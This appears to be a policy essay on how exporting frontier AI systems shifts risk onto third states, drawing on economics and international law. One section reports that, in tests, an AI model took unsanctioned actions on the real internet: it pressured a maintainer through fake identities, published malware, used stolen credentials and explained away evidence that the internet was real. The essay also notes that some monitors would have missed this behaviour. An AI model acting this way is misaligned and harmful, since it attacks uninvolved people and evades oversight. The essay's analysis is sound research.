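Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data, so someone who steals the model has no filter to switch off. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined this method in open-weight protein models. In October 2026, its *Updates on AISI's work* described the method as effective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of data. Someone with a copy of the model might therefore be able to restore the missing knowledge.

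GCSP notes that California requires companies to report the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident. The law shows that legislators take theft seriously, but not how often it happens. Hosted access protects the weights better because they stay with the supplier. However, users can still copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic found one case of illicit distillation involving its Fable or Mythos-class models.

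### Systems that act outside their operators' control

The risks described so far involve somebody who wants to cause harm or steal something. But the system might also harm outsiders while completing a legitimate task for B's users. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* argues that the harms of AI agents can easily cross borders because many agents work online. Several tests in 2026 showed that such a system can reach real people and companies that have nothing to do with its task.

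One of these tests was itself a kind of transfer, because Anthropic, an American company, had supplied Claude Mythos 5 to AISI in Britain. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cybersecurity challenges on simulated networks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

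Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. That rate should not be applied to ordinary use, because the test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to find out what the models could do. Errors in some of the instructions also suggested that no permitted solution existed.

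After OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs, making up three incidents, involved unauthorised access to real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. One of these belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into the company's systems. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

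The published accounts do not name the victims, so it is unclear which of them were outside the countries running the tests. But the software was available to anyone on the internet, in any country, for about an hour.

In July, Anthropic thought these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. By September it had changed its mind, adding a fourth incident and concluding that the models had shown recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated despite clear signs that it was real. The company also said that no model in the four incidents pursued a goal beyond its task or tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it examined in depth.

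In AISI's October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the attack on the software project in a simulation to test whether clearer information would have changed the model's behaviour. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even though it often said, when they asked it directly, that this would harm a real person. When they also added an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

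Eight models were tested in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or less for the other six, including zero for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

The low rates are hard to interpret because the newer Claude models often suspected that they were in a safety test. GPT-6 Astra poses a different problem because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated. All the scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, and each began after earlier attempts had failed. The figures are good evidence that the July attack wasn't a freak event, but C can't use them to estimate how often an agent doing office work in B would attack it.

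The findings do weaken a promise B might make to C that its officials will watch the system closely. Anthropic found that monitors designed to examine a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to treat everything as simulated. Its newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably. B's officials would therefore need to have suitable tools and use them while the system was running.

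### What the transfer adds

C may face many of these risks before A exports anything. Users in A can attack C too, thieves can steal the model from its developer, and a test in A can go wrong. The incidents in Anthropic's pre-release evaluations exposed outsiders to risk before foreign customers had those models. To judge a transfer, one has to compare C's risk with and without it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 people in A use the system and that one user in 100,000 carries out a serious attack on C each year. The expected number of attacks is then 0.1 a year. If 5,000 people in B gain access and misuse it at the same rate, they add 0.05. C's risk rises by half, but two-thirds of the new total existed before the transfer. If B supervises its users badly and their rate is four times as high, they add 0.2 instead, and most of C's risk now comes from the transfer, even though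 B has half as many users as A. Who receives access and how they are supervised can therefore matter more than how many people receive it.

The comparison should also include what B would use instead. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones in late 2025. Refusing a transfer may therefore protect C from a given level of capability for only a few months. That delay could be valuable if C's hospitals use it to repair their systems, but refusal could also leave C worse off, because no supplier monitors a user in B who turns to an open-weight model.

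A supplier that can withdraw hosted access may still act too late. Anthropic disrupted the espionage and criminal operations only after the attackers had stolen data. AISI ended its runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July. Anthropic did not identify its fourth incident, from January, until August. Withdrawing access protects C from further attacks only if somebody has noticed an earlier one. Tran places attacks on critical infrastructure among the harms that need a rapid, coordinated response, which a supplier cannot provide if it reviews its records months later.

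If B has its own copy, the supplier normally sees none of the activity, so supervision falls to B's officials. Even so, a single copy in a well-guarded government laboratory may endanger C less than hosted access for millions of poorly vetted users. Copying is still much more serious because a mistake about the recipient may be permanent.

The risk to C also depends on the terms of access. AISI was able to switch off the cyber safeguards because the developers trusted it as a tester. A government that wants a model for security work may ask to do the same, since filters that stop criminals can also hinder people testing their own networks. If the supplier agrees, hosted access protects C less.

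### Repairs that protect other states

A transfer can also make C safer. Countries share much of their software, so when engineers in B find a flaw and help repair it, they may prevent criminals from using it against hospitals in C. Anthropic set up a coalition, Project Glasswing, that uses Mythos to find and repair flaws in open-source software. According to Tech Jack Solutions, by May 2026 the project had identified a flaw in curl, a tool that programs worldwide use to move data. A repair to curl helps C even if C has no access to Mythos.

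A policy that counted only attacks would leave out this benefit to outsiders. If B receives the system for defensive work and reports what it finds, the transfer may reduce C's total risk even though some danger of misuse remains. But benefits, like harms, must be compared with what would have happened without the transfer. If engineers in A would have found the flaw in curl just as soon, the transfer did not make C any safer in that respect. B adds most when its engineers examine widely used software that nobody else was going to check.

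C also has to install the fix. Anthropic describes attackers who race to exploit flaws after a fix is released but before everyone has installed it. A hospital in C that takes six months to update its computers may be in more danger during those months than if nobody had found the flaw, though it will be safer once it updates.

B may prefer to keep a flaw secret so that its intelligence service can use it. The same search would then leave C exposed to B and to anyone else who found the flaw. A supplier that hosts the model might be able to check from its records whether B reported the flaws it found. If B has its own copy, A and C would largely have to rely on what B tells them.

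## Why would a state accept a risk that falls mostly on others?

A state may agree to a dangerous transfer because it gets much of the benefit and would suffer only a little of the harm. Suppose a company in state A offers a powerful AI system to state B. B expects to gain $40 billion from using the system, after paying for it, and A expects to gain $10 billion from the sale. The transfer also adds a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe costing $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world produces in a year. B would suffer 2% of that damage, A 25%, and third states the remaining 73%.

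Each party's expected loss is its share of the damage multiplied by the 0.1% chance. This is the average it would lose each time if it took the same gamble many times.

| | Benefit | Damage if the catastrophe happens | Expected loss | Expected net result | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (importer) | $40 billion | $2 trillion | $2 billion | +$38 billion | 2% |
| A (exporter) | $10 billion | $25 trillion | $25 billion | −$15 billion | 0.04% |
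| A and B together | $50 billion | $27 trillion | $27 billion | +$23 billion | 0.185% |
| Third states | none | $73 trillion | $73 billion | −$73 billion | 0% |
| World | $50 billion | $100 trillion | $100 billion | −$50 billion | 0.05% |

A party breaks even when the probability of harm equals its benefit divided by the damage it would suffer. For B, $40 billion divided by $2 trillion is 2%, so B would still want the system if the probability were nearly twenty times as high. For A and B together, $50 billion divided by $27 trillion is 0.185%. For the world, $50 billion divided by $100 trillion is 0.05%. At any probability between 0.05% and 0.185%, A and B can profit from a deal that leaves the world worse off.

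A would turn this deal down if B offered only the asking price, because A's expected loss exceeds its benefit by $15 billion. But B could pay another $20 billion and still gain $18 billion, while A would gain $5 billion. Prior informed consent treats the importing state as the party that needs protection, but here the importer pays extra to persuade a reluctant exporter to sell.

That bargain assumes A's government controls the sale and counts the damage to its whole population. A company deciding alone would count only its own losses, and it can't lose more than it owns. If the catastrophe bankrupted a company worth $1 trillion, its expected loss would be $1 billion. If it expected to earn more than that from the sale, it would need no extra payment from B.

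### What the example leaves out

Third states may benefit too. Suppose the transfer also led to medicines and software repairs worth $50 billion to them. The world as a whole would then break even at a probability of 0.1%, but third states would still expect to lose $23 billion, and some might get none of the benefits.

In expected value, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 trillion is also no worse than a certain loss of $100 billion. Most people would consider it worse, since the world could absorb the smaller loss but might never recover from the larger one. If every state counted catastrophic damage at three times its dollar cost, all the thresholds would fall by two-thirds, to about 0.06% for the pair and 0.017% for the world. A and B would then abandon the deal at a probability of 0.1%, because B could no longer afford to compensate A, and their own fear of catastrophe would protect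 C. But they would still go ahead at 0.05%, which is about three times the new threshold for the world.

The importer's size also matters. If B were a large economy that would suffer 17% of the damage instead of 2%, leaving 58% to third states, the pair's threshold would drop to about 0.12%. A and B would still gain $8 billion at a probability of 0.1%, but they would not go ahead if the estimated probability were slightly higher.

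The precise probability is the least realistic feature of the example. Nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of an event that has never happened, and a small disagreement about the figure can change whether the world should expect to gain from the transfer. If the true figure were 0.04%, the expected gain would be $10 billion. B's officials might sincerely believe the lower figure, but believing it would also suit them. A third state gets nothing from the deal, so it would be tempted to exaggerate the danger and would lose nothing by doing so.

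### Bargains that leave someone out

Economists have studied similar bargains between companies. *Contracting with Externalities* (Segal 1999) models a seller dealing with several buyers when each purchase affects the other buyers. An externality is an effect on someone that the people making a deal don't have to pay for. In one example, a manufacturer supplies two competing firms, and the consumer price falls as the firms sell more.

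Suppose a manufacturer sells a product through two firms, the price equals 1 minus the total quantity, and production costs nothing. The combined profit of all three is highest when the total is 1/2, for instance if each firm takes 1/4. But if the first firm has already bought its 1/4 and the manufacturer negotiates privately with the second, those two do best by trading 3/8 instead, even though the extra goods lower the price for everyone. The first firm loses two dollars for every dollar they gain by departing from the original plan. They ignore its losses when they bargain, though they aren't trying to hurt it.

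Unlike the first firm, which had a contract and might have insisted on better terms, C has no contract. Segal measures efficiency by the combined gains of the seller and its potential buyers, and acknowledges in a footnote that this measure "does not have a normative appeal" when a deal affects people outside that group. A and B could therefore strike a bargain that is efficient by this measure but leaves the world $50 billion poorer.

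Segal's model also helps explain why an importer might agree to import something it would rather nobody had. In another invented case, two neighbouring states, B and D, can each buy an AI system. If neither buys it, neither gains or loses. If only one buys it, the buyer gains $3 billion before paying for it, while the other loses $6 billion because attackers can use the system against it. If both buy it, each loses $1 billion before payment, since better defences don't fully make up for the new attackers.

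At a price of $2 billion, B does better by buying, whether or not D buys. If D refuses, B gains $1 billion by buying. If D buys, B loses $3 billion by buying and $6 billion by refusing. D is in the same position, so both buy, and each ends up $3 billion worse off than if neither had. Including the seller's $4 billion in revenue, the two buyers and the seller together lose $2 billion.

If each neighbour expected the other to buy, the seller could charge even more, up to $5 billion, the difference between losing $6 billion and losing $1 billion. A seller can thus earn more when its sales make refusal worse for buyers. Segal proves that where sales harm those who refuse, and the seller commits to public offers, the total sold is at least as large as would be best for the seller and buyers together. The proof requires that their combined gain depend only on the total sold, and that all buyers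 purchase in units of the same size. It doesn't show that every such market sells too much, because the total may be exactly right.

Countries rarely fit the first condition, since it matters a great deal whether the buyer is a friendly neighbour or a hostile one. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) model a sale in which the harm depends on both who gets the object and who suffers from the sale. A country can stay out of the bidding and still be harmed if another buyer wins. When these harms are large compared with what the object is worth to its buyers, the seller makes the most money by keeping it and charging the countries that fear a sale.

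They compare this with Ukraine after the Soviet Union broke up. Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles, and the United States and Russia feared that weapons or nuclear material would spread to other countries. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear arms and received large payments from both countries. American payments in 1994 included $350 million in economic aid and the same amount towards dismantling the weapons.

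In the $100 trillion example, third states could in principle do the same. They expect to lose $73 billion from a deal that is worth only $23 billion to A and B, so they could pay the two to abandon it and still be better off. But well over a hundred governments would have to split the payment, and each would be tempted to let the others pay. The model of Jehiel and colleagues also assumes that the seller has one object and can commit to its announced terms. An AI company can sell access to the same system repeatedly, so outsiders who had paid it not to supply B might then face a similar demand about D.

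### Twenty chances to make a mistake

So far B has known the odds and followed its own interests. A well-meaning government that counted every country's losses could still misjudge the danger, and the more governments can decide, the more likely it is that at least one will. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone. Each makes its own estimate of how much good acting would do, with some random error. Whether anyone acts then depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be too high even if the average estimate is about right.

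If each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, and their errors are independent, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Suppose 20 states consider a harmful transfer, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly agreeing to it. The chance that all 20 refuse is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one agrees is about 64%. With 50 states, that chance rises to about 92%.

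A single mistake matters most if the importer receives a copy of the system, because the supplier can't cut off access later. The calculation also assumes that any state that agrees will find a supplier. If A is the only possible supplier and its government refuses, the number of willing importers makes no difference. When several countries have companies that can provide such systems, the same calculation applies to the suppliers.

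Governments' errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, because governments read the same safety reports, consult many of the same experts and depend on the developer for much of what they know. If all 20 relied on a single assessment with a 5% chance of error, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of any mistaken agreement would fall from 64% to 5%. With four independent assessments, each shared by five governments, the chance would be about 19%.

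Shared evidence does not by itself reduce the average number of mistakes, which is one mistaken agreement for every 20 decisions in all three cases. With a single assessment, the mistakes come together, so 20 countries wrongly accept the system at once. Twenty mistakes may be no worse than one if a single leaked copy would do all the damage, but they would be much worse if each recipient added its own dangerous users. Sharing evidence clearly helps when it makes the assessment more accurate. Bostrom and colleagues recommend it as a first line of defence, though they expect some disagreement to remain even after full discussion.

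Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many people who acted against the majority turned out to be right, and they are unsure whether the world would have done better if everyone had followed their advice to hold back. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical reply, emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have had too little independent action for other reasons. The dispute matters for AI because wrongly refusing a transfer means losing its benefits. If 20 states could each veto a beneficial transfer, and each had a 5% chance of wrongly doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would block it.

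However, an importer can endanger others even when it judges the risk correctly. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone aims at the common good, but an importer may act in its own interest. In the $100 trillion example, B gains from the transfer at any probability below 2%, so it might agree even if it knew the exact probability.

### Who asked for Claude Mythos

Events in 2026 are a partial test of these ideas, because institutions in several countries asked for an AI system that its developer considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic unveiled the system, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and in principle exploit them. Anthropic decided to give it first to members of Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. The 11 launch partners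 were mostly large American technology companies. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among them, and no European bank was included, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*.

Foreign requests for access followed almost at once. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026), published ten days after the launch, names three Indian payment companies, One97 Communications, Razorpay and Pine Labs, that wanted to look for weaknesses in their own systems. In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, urged the European Union to demand access, arguing that European banks couldn't otherwise test their defences realistically against an attacker who had the model. Euro-area finance ministers discussed the matter in Brussels on 4 May without result.

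By then the US government also had a say, and the White House had blocked Anthropic's proposal to extend access to about 70 more organisations. The Next Web reports that officials thought a model able to write attack code was unsafe to distribute widely, and that the facilities, access controls and monitoring for a larger group of users did not yet exist. The first concern had some support, since unauthorised users had got into Mythos soon after its limited launch.

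The European Commission spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, including in four or five meetings, but did not get it. It is unclear how much Washington was responsible. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, describes opposition from Washington, but also quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who suggested that Anthropic may have wanted only testers it could trust to prevent leaks. The EU's AI Office lacked the record of such work that Britain's AI Security Institute had. Meanwhile, OpenAI was sharing its own cybersecurity model with the EU, so an importer turned away by one supplier could go to another.

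Japan did better. The news site Semafor reported that three Japanese banks had apparently received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests that governments had begun discussing access with each other. But Semafor didn't report who approved the banks' access or why, so its story doesn't show that Japan traded something for it.

Early in June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost it again within days.

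### The order of 12 June and its withdrawal

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic employees.

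The stated ground was diversion, the risk that the wrong people might get the models after a legitimate export. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says officials sought assurances that nobody could use the models to harm the United States. Anthropic understood the immediate cause to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that the method had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.

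Anthropic had no quick way of telling foreigners from Americans, so it responded to the order by switching both models off for every customer. Some organisations in the original testing programme kept access to the older Mythos Preview, including the security company Dragos and the network company Cisco. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*).

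The legal basis was new as well. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously not considered remote use of software an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Treating hosted access as an export gave the US government control over access that might otherwise have needed only the company's agreement. An American customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers.

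On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". He wrote in his letter that the company and the government had made significant progress in their work on the risks, according to Fortune (2026). Albergotti and Smith (2026) report in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the model went to more than 100 institutions, all of them American. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it, but the foreign governments and banks that had been asking for access since April could not. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

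Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In a statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he referred to a new evaluation of the diversion risks by his department's Bureau of Industry and Security. According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic had promised in return to actively look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity to it. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions.

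The third promise shows that the two sides were not negotiating about C's safety. If a user in B attacked hospitals in C, Anthropic would have to tell the United States, but neither Anthropic nor the US government would have to tell C.

Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The next day, when the London policy institute Chatham House published its commentary *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic and the US government were still working out which foreign partners would get Mythos 5. Britain's AI Security Institute had the model by 25 July, when agents in its tests began taking unsanctioned actions against outsiders. Nobody had asked those outsiders whether they would accept the risk. It is less clear which other foreign institutions received Mythos 5 in the second half of the year.

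### Whose interests the decisions reflected

None of these accounts mentions the United States or Anthropic consulting a country about the danger that someone else's access might pose to it. At the G7 summit in June, leaders discussed a scheme for giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI, but the countries in those talks hoped to be partners. A country that expected to stay outside the scheme and bear some of its risks had no comparable forum in which to object.

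Switzerland came closest to raising such an objection. In April its financial regulator, FINMA, publicly warned that giving out Mythos broadly and immediately could itself endanger Swiss banks, because it feared that what the model found would overwhelm their security teams. Switzerland had no formal right to an answer. FINMA was also thinking mainly about use by Swiss banks, so its warning was partly the view of a possible importer.

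Importers wanted the system, as the $100 trillion example predicts, and their published arguments concerned their own banks and companies. The exporting state complicates the example because it held back, and its company and government had different interests. Anthropic wanted to supply more customers in April and May, while the White House worried about harm that might reach the United States. A's separate threshold of 0.04% in the example describes a government in that position, which may refuse a transfer that the importer and the company both want.

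When A refuses for its own sake, C may benefit by accident. The US order briefly kept Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from everyone, including people who might have used them against other countries. But A has no reason to refuse when the danger falls only on C, and it may reopen access once its own concerns are met. On 26 June the US government reopened access for American institutions first, although users in the United States could still have used the models to attack someone abroad.

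These decisions are weaker evidence of what importers would do if they faced a clear danger to others. No government published an estimate of the harm that its own access might cause elsewhere, so we can't tell whether any of them knowingly accepted a serious risk. The requests also came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over military uses of the company's models. That dispute may have influenced decisions that officials explained on security grounds.

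### Asking for the model in self-defence

Most of the institutions that asked for Mythos said they needed it to protect themselves. This fits who was asking, though any buyer might say it. Central banks, payment companies and a cybersecurity agency all have systems that criminals would like to break into, and American competitors were already using Mythos to find their own flaws. The Bundesbank argued that European banks would be safer with the model than without it.

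Politicians had other motives too. Some members of the European Parliament spoke of digital sovereignty and wanted access on equal terms with the Americans. When Fable 5 went offline, the British member of Parliament Al Carns complained that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost a tool they used. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) collects similar reactions from France, Finland and Germany, where politicians feared depending on technology that a foreign government could switch off. Fable 5 was a general product with hundreds of millions of potential users, so commercial benefits explain more of the demand for it than for Mythos.

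B's position is different if it wants the system because others already have it. Like the neighbours in the second invented case, it may agree to a transfer that it wishes nobody had begun. Refusing would put B in danger too, so it isn't simply trading C's safety for profit. That pressure certainly makes B more likely to agree, though whether consent given under it has less moral force is a separate question.

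One agreement may also make the next more likely. If B's users can use the system to attack C, C has a reason to want it for protection. C may then ask for access, adding to the danger facing some other state. Chatham House warned that a "trusted partners" scheme would increase fears of a cybersecurity gap between countries with access and those without it. A scheme that admitted more countries would narrow the gap, but it would also add users and opportunities for leaks.

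The $100 trillion example shows why it helps to find out what an importer wants. Suppose $30 billion of B's $40 billion benefit comes from avoiding cyberattacks and $10 billion from ordinary commercial use. The world's expected loss is still $100 billion, so B's defensive motive does not make the transfer safer for anyone else. But A might be able to protect B without transferring the system, for instance by using it to find flaws in shared software and sending B the repairs.

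If that prevented all the attacks at negligible cost, the transfer itself would be worth only $10 billion each to A and B, and their combined threshold would fall from 0.185% to 0.074%. At a probability of 0.1%, their expected loss of $27 billion would exceed their remaining benefit of $20 billion. They would then have no reason to go ahead, and C would be safer without needing a veto.

Real repairs from outside would cover only part of what European banks need. Software that many countries use is the easiest for outsiders to fix, and Anthropic's partners were already working on it. But the banks also have old systems of their own, which outsiders can't examine without access to sensitive data. European governments might reasonably prefer to let the banks use the model themselves, even if that leaves other countries with more of the risk.

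## Does the importer's consent make a transfer lawful towards other states?

Suppose criminals in B have used the AI system to shut down hospitals in C, as in the opening example. C complains to A, which replies that it told B about the dangers and that B agreed in writing. Under international law, B's consent may protect A against a claim by B, but not against one by C. C must still show that A or B owed it a legal duty, and general international law gives C much less than the power to refuse that the Basel Convention gives an importing state.

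### Whom consent excuses

Under Article 20 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), a state that validly consents to another state's act can't then treat the act as a wrong against itself, provided the other state stays within the limits of the consent. If B lets A station troops on its territory for a year, B can't complain of their presence during that year, but it can if they stay longer. The Commission is a group of legal experts that the UN General Assembly created to write down and develop international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law.

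Under paragraph 9 of the commentary on Article 20, when an act needs the consent of several states, one state's consent does not excuse it towards the others. The commentary's example is the customs union that Germany and Austria proposed in March 1931. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles had obliged Germany to respect Austria's independence, and the Treaty of Saint-Germain had obliged Austria to preserve it. Each state owed its duty to the victorious powers, so the other's agreement to the union could not have released it from that duty.

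The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, considered the plan that summer. In September it advised, by eight votes to seven, that the union would break a further promise Austria had made in 1922 to protect its economic independence. The two governments had given up the plan two days earlier.

The customs union resembles an AI transfer in that two willing partners made a deal and outsiders feared the consequences. But Germany and Austria had made treaty promises to France and the other objectors. C may have no such promise, and Article 20 does not create one. The article only stops A from using B's consent to escape a duty that A already owes to C.

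For AI, B's consent may have little legal effect even between A and B. Basel, Rotterdam and Cartagena make certain exports unlawful unless the importing state consents. No general rule of international law does the same for software, so a company in A can usually sell subscriptions in B without the permission of B's government, unless B's law requires it. B's consent matters mainly if the system later harms B, because B would then find it harder to blame A.

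The consent must also be valid. According to the commentary, a state has to give it freely and express it clearly, so A can't assume that B would have agreed if asked. The official who gives it must have the authority to. Error, fraud, corruption or coercion can invalidate it. If A's government hid tests in which the system had attacked outsiders, B could argue that it had consented in error. Just as consent to commercial flights does not cover planes carrying troops, consent to hosted access with cyber safeguards would not cover a copy of the model without those safeguards.

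Competitive pressure probably does not count as coercion. The commentary refers for guidance to the rules on the validity of treaties, which cover threats against a state's representatives and the threat or use of force. A state that buys a system only because its neighbour has one faces neither, so its consent is legally valid.

If A and B signed a treaty making B alone answerable for attacks by B's users, C would keep any claim it had against A. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. But the rule also means that if B promises A that it will police its users, C normally can't enforce the promise unless A and B meant to give C that right.

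### The duty of prevention

C therefore needs a duty that binds A or B without any special promise. The best candidate is the duty of prevention, which began with disputes between neighbours. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal ruled on fumes from a smelter at Trail, Canada, that had damaged land in Washington State. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause serious injury of this kind in another state. The International Court of Justice took a similar view in 1949, after two British warships struck mines in Albania's part of the Corfu Channel. It found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships.

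A second set of articles from the International Law Commission, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), turns the duty into a procedure. The articles cover lawful activities that carry a risk of significant harm to other states, including a low probability of disastrous harm. "Significant" means more than detectable, but not necessarily serious or substantial. The state where the activity takes place (the state of origin) must require its own prior authorisation for the activity and base that decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad.

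If the assessment finds a risk of significant harm, the state of origin must notify the states likely to suffer it and send them the information the assessment was based on. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding on authorisation. Any of the states concerned can then ask for consultations to find precautions acceptable to all of them. If they can't agree, the state of origin may still go ahead, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

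Article 10 lists what the states should weigh in those talks. One factor is the activity's importance to the state of origin compared with the harm it could do elsewhere. Another is whether an alternative could give similar results with less risk. For an AI transfer, that could mean sending B software repairs instead of the system. The states should also consider who is willing to pay for precautions. If C wanted closer monitoring than A had to provide anyway, it might be reasonable to expect C to share the cost.

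Under Article 11, a state that has received no notice but has reasonable grounds to believe that an activity threatens it can send a documented explanation and ask for the procedure to begin. If the state of origin refuses, it must give reasons, and it must then consult if the other state is not satisfied. During the talks it may have to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. Most governments learned about Claude Mythos from the news, so Article 11 would have been the relevant article for them. But they would have needed evidence of a risk to themselves, and the developer held much of that evidence. Article 14 also allows the state of origin to withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, though it must still share as much as it can.

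The standard throughout is due diligence, which the International Law Commission describes as the care expected of "a good Government". More dangerous activities require more care. A state that has taken proper care does not breach the duty merely because harm follows.

These articles are not a treaty either. The General Assembly only "took note" of them, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023), a history by the lawyer who led the later stages of the work. The six-month wait, for example, may not bind any state as customary law. The central steps have more authority. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken general international law by building a road along its river border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact. Although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm, the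 Court declared that Costa Rica had acted unlawfully. It awarded no compensation for the road.

### Lake Lanoux and the missing veto

The leading case on whether C could insist that the transfer wait until it agrees is the *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)* (1957). Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows through the River Carol into Spain. France wanted to divert the water over a drop of 789 metres to generate electricity, then return the same amount to the Carol before the river reached the border. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty and its additional act required France to obtain Spain's agreement first.

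The tribunal rejected Spain's arguments. *Other Tribunals*, the International Water Law Project's collection of case summaries, explains that France had promised to keep the volume of water unchanged. France had to consult Spain genuinely and give its interests reasonable weight, but it didn't need Spain's agreement. Requiring agreement would have let Spain block what France did on its own territory, and the tribunal wouldn't assume such a restriction without clear evidence that states had accepted it.

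The International Law Commission relied on this award when it decided that states likely to suffer harm should have no veto, recalling the tribunal's warning that such a state might block negotiations in bad faith. So under general law, B's consent does not waive C's rights, but C is entitled only to be consulted and to have A and B take due care. B can refuse a waste shipment under the Basel Convention for almost any reason, whereas C must produce evidence and is then entitled only to be heard. Lithuania faced this limit when Belarus built a nuclear power station at Ostrovets, near their border. Article 17 of the Cartagena Protocol leaves the neighbours of a gene drive release in much the same position.

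In Lake Lanoux, Spain was going to receive as much water as before, and the tribunal remarked that nobody had clearly argued that the works would create an abnormal risk. The decision therefore does not establish that consultation is always enough. A release of a contagious pathogen, or an AI system likely to help someone make one, would be very different. Due diligence may then require A to refuse the transfer because no available precaution is good enough. C's objection alone would not decide the matter, since A makes the first judgement, but a court could later find that A had judged wrongly.

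The procedure also suits a reservoir better than an AI model. France had to consult one neighbour, but A might have to consult nearly every country. Six months is a long wait for AI. If the United States had notified other governments when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the newer Fable 5 would have come out about four months before their replies were due.

### When the possible victims are everyone

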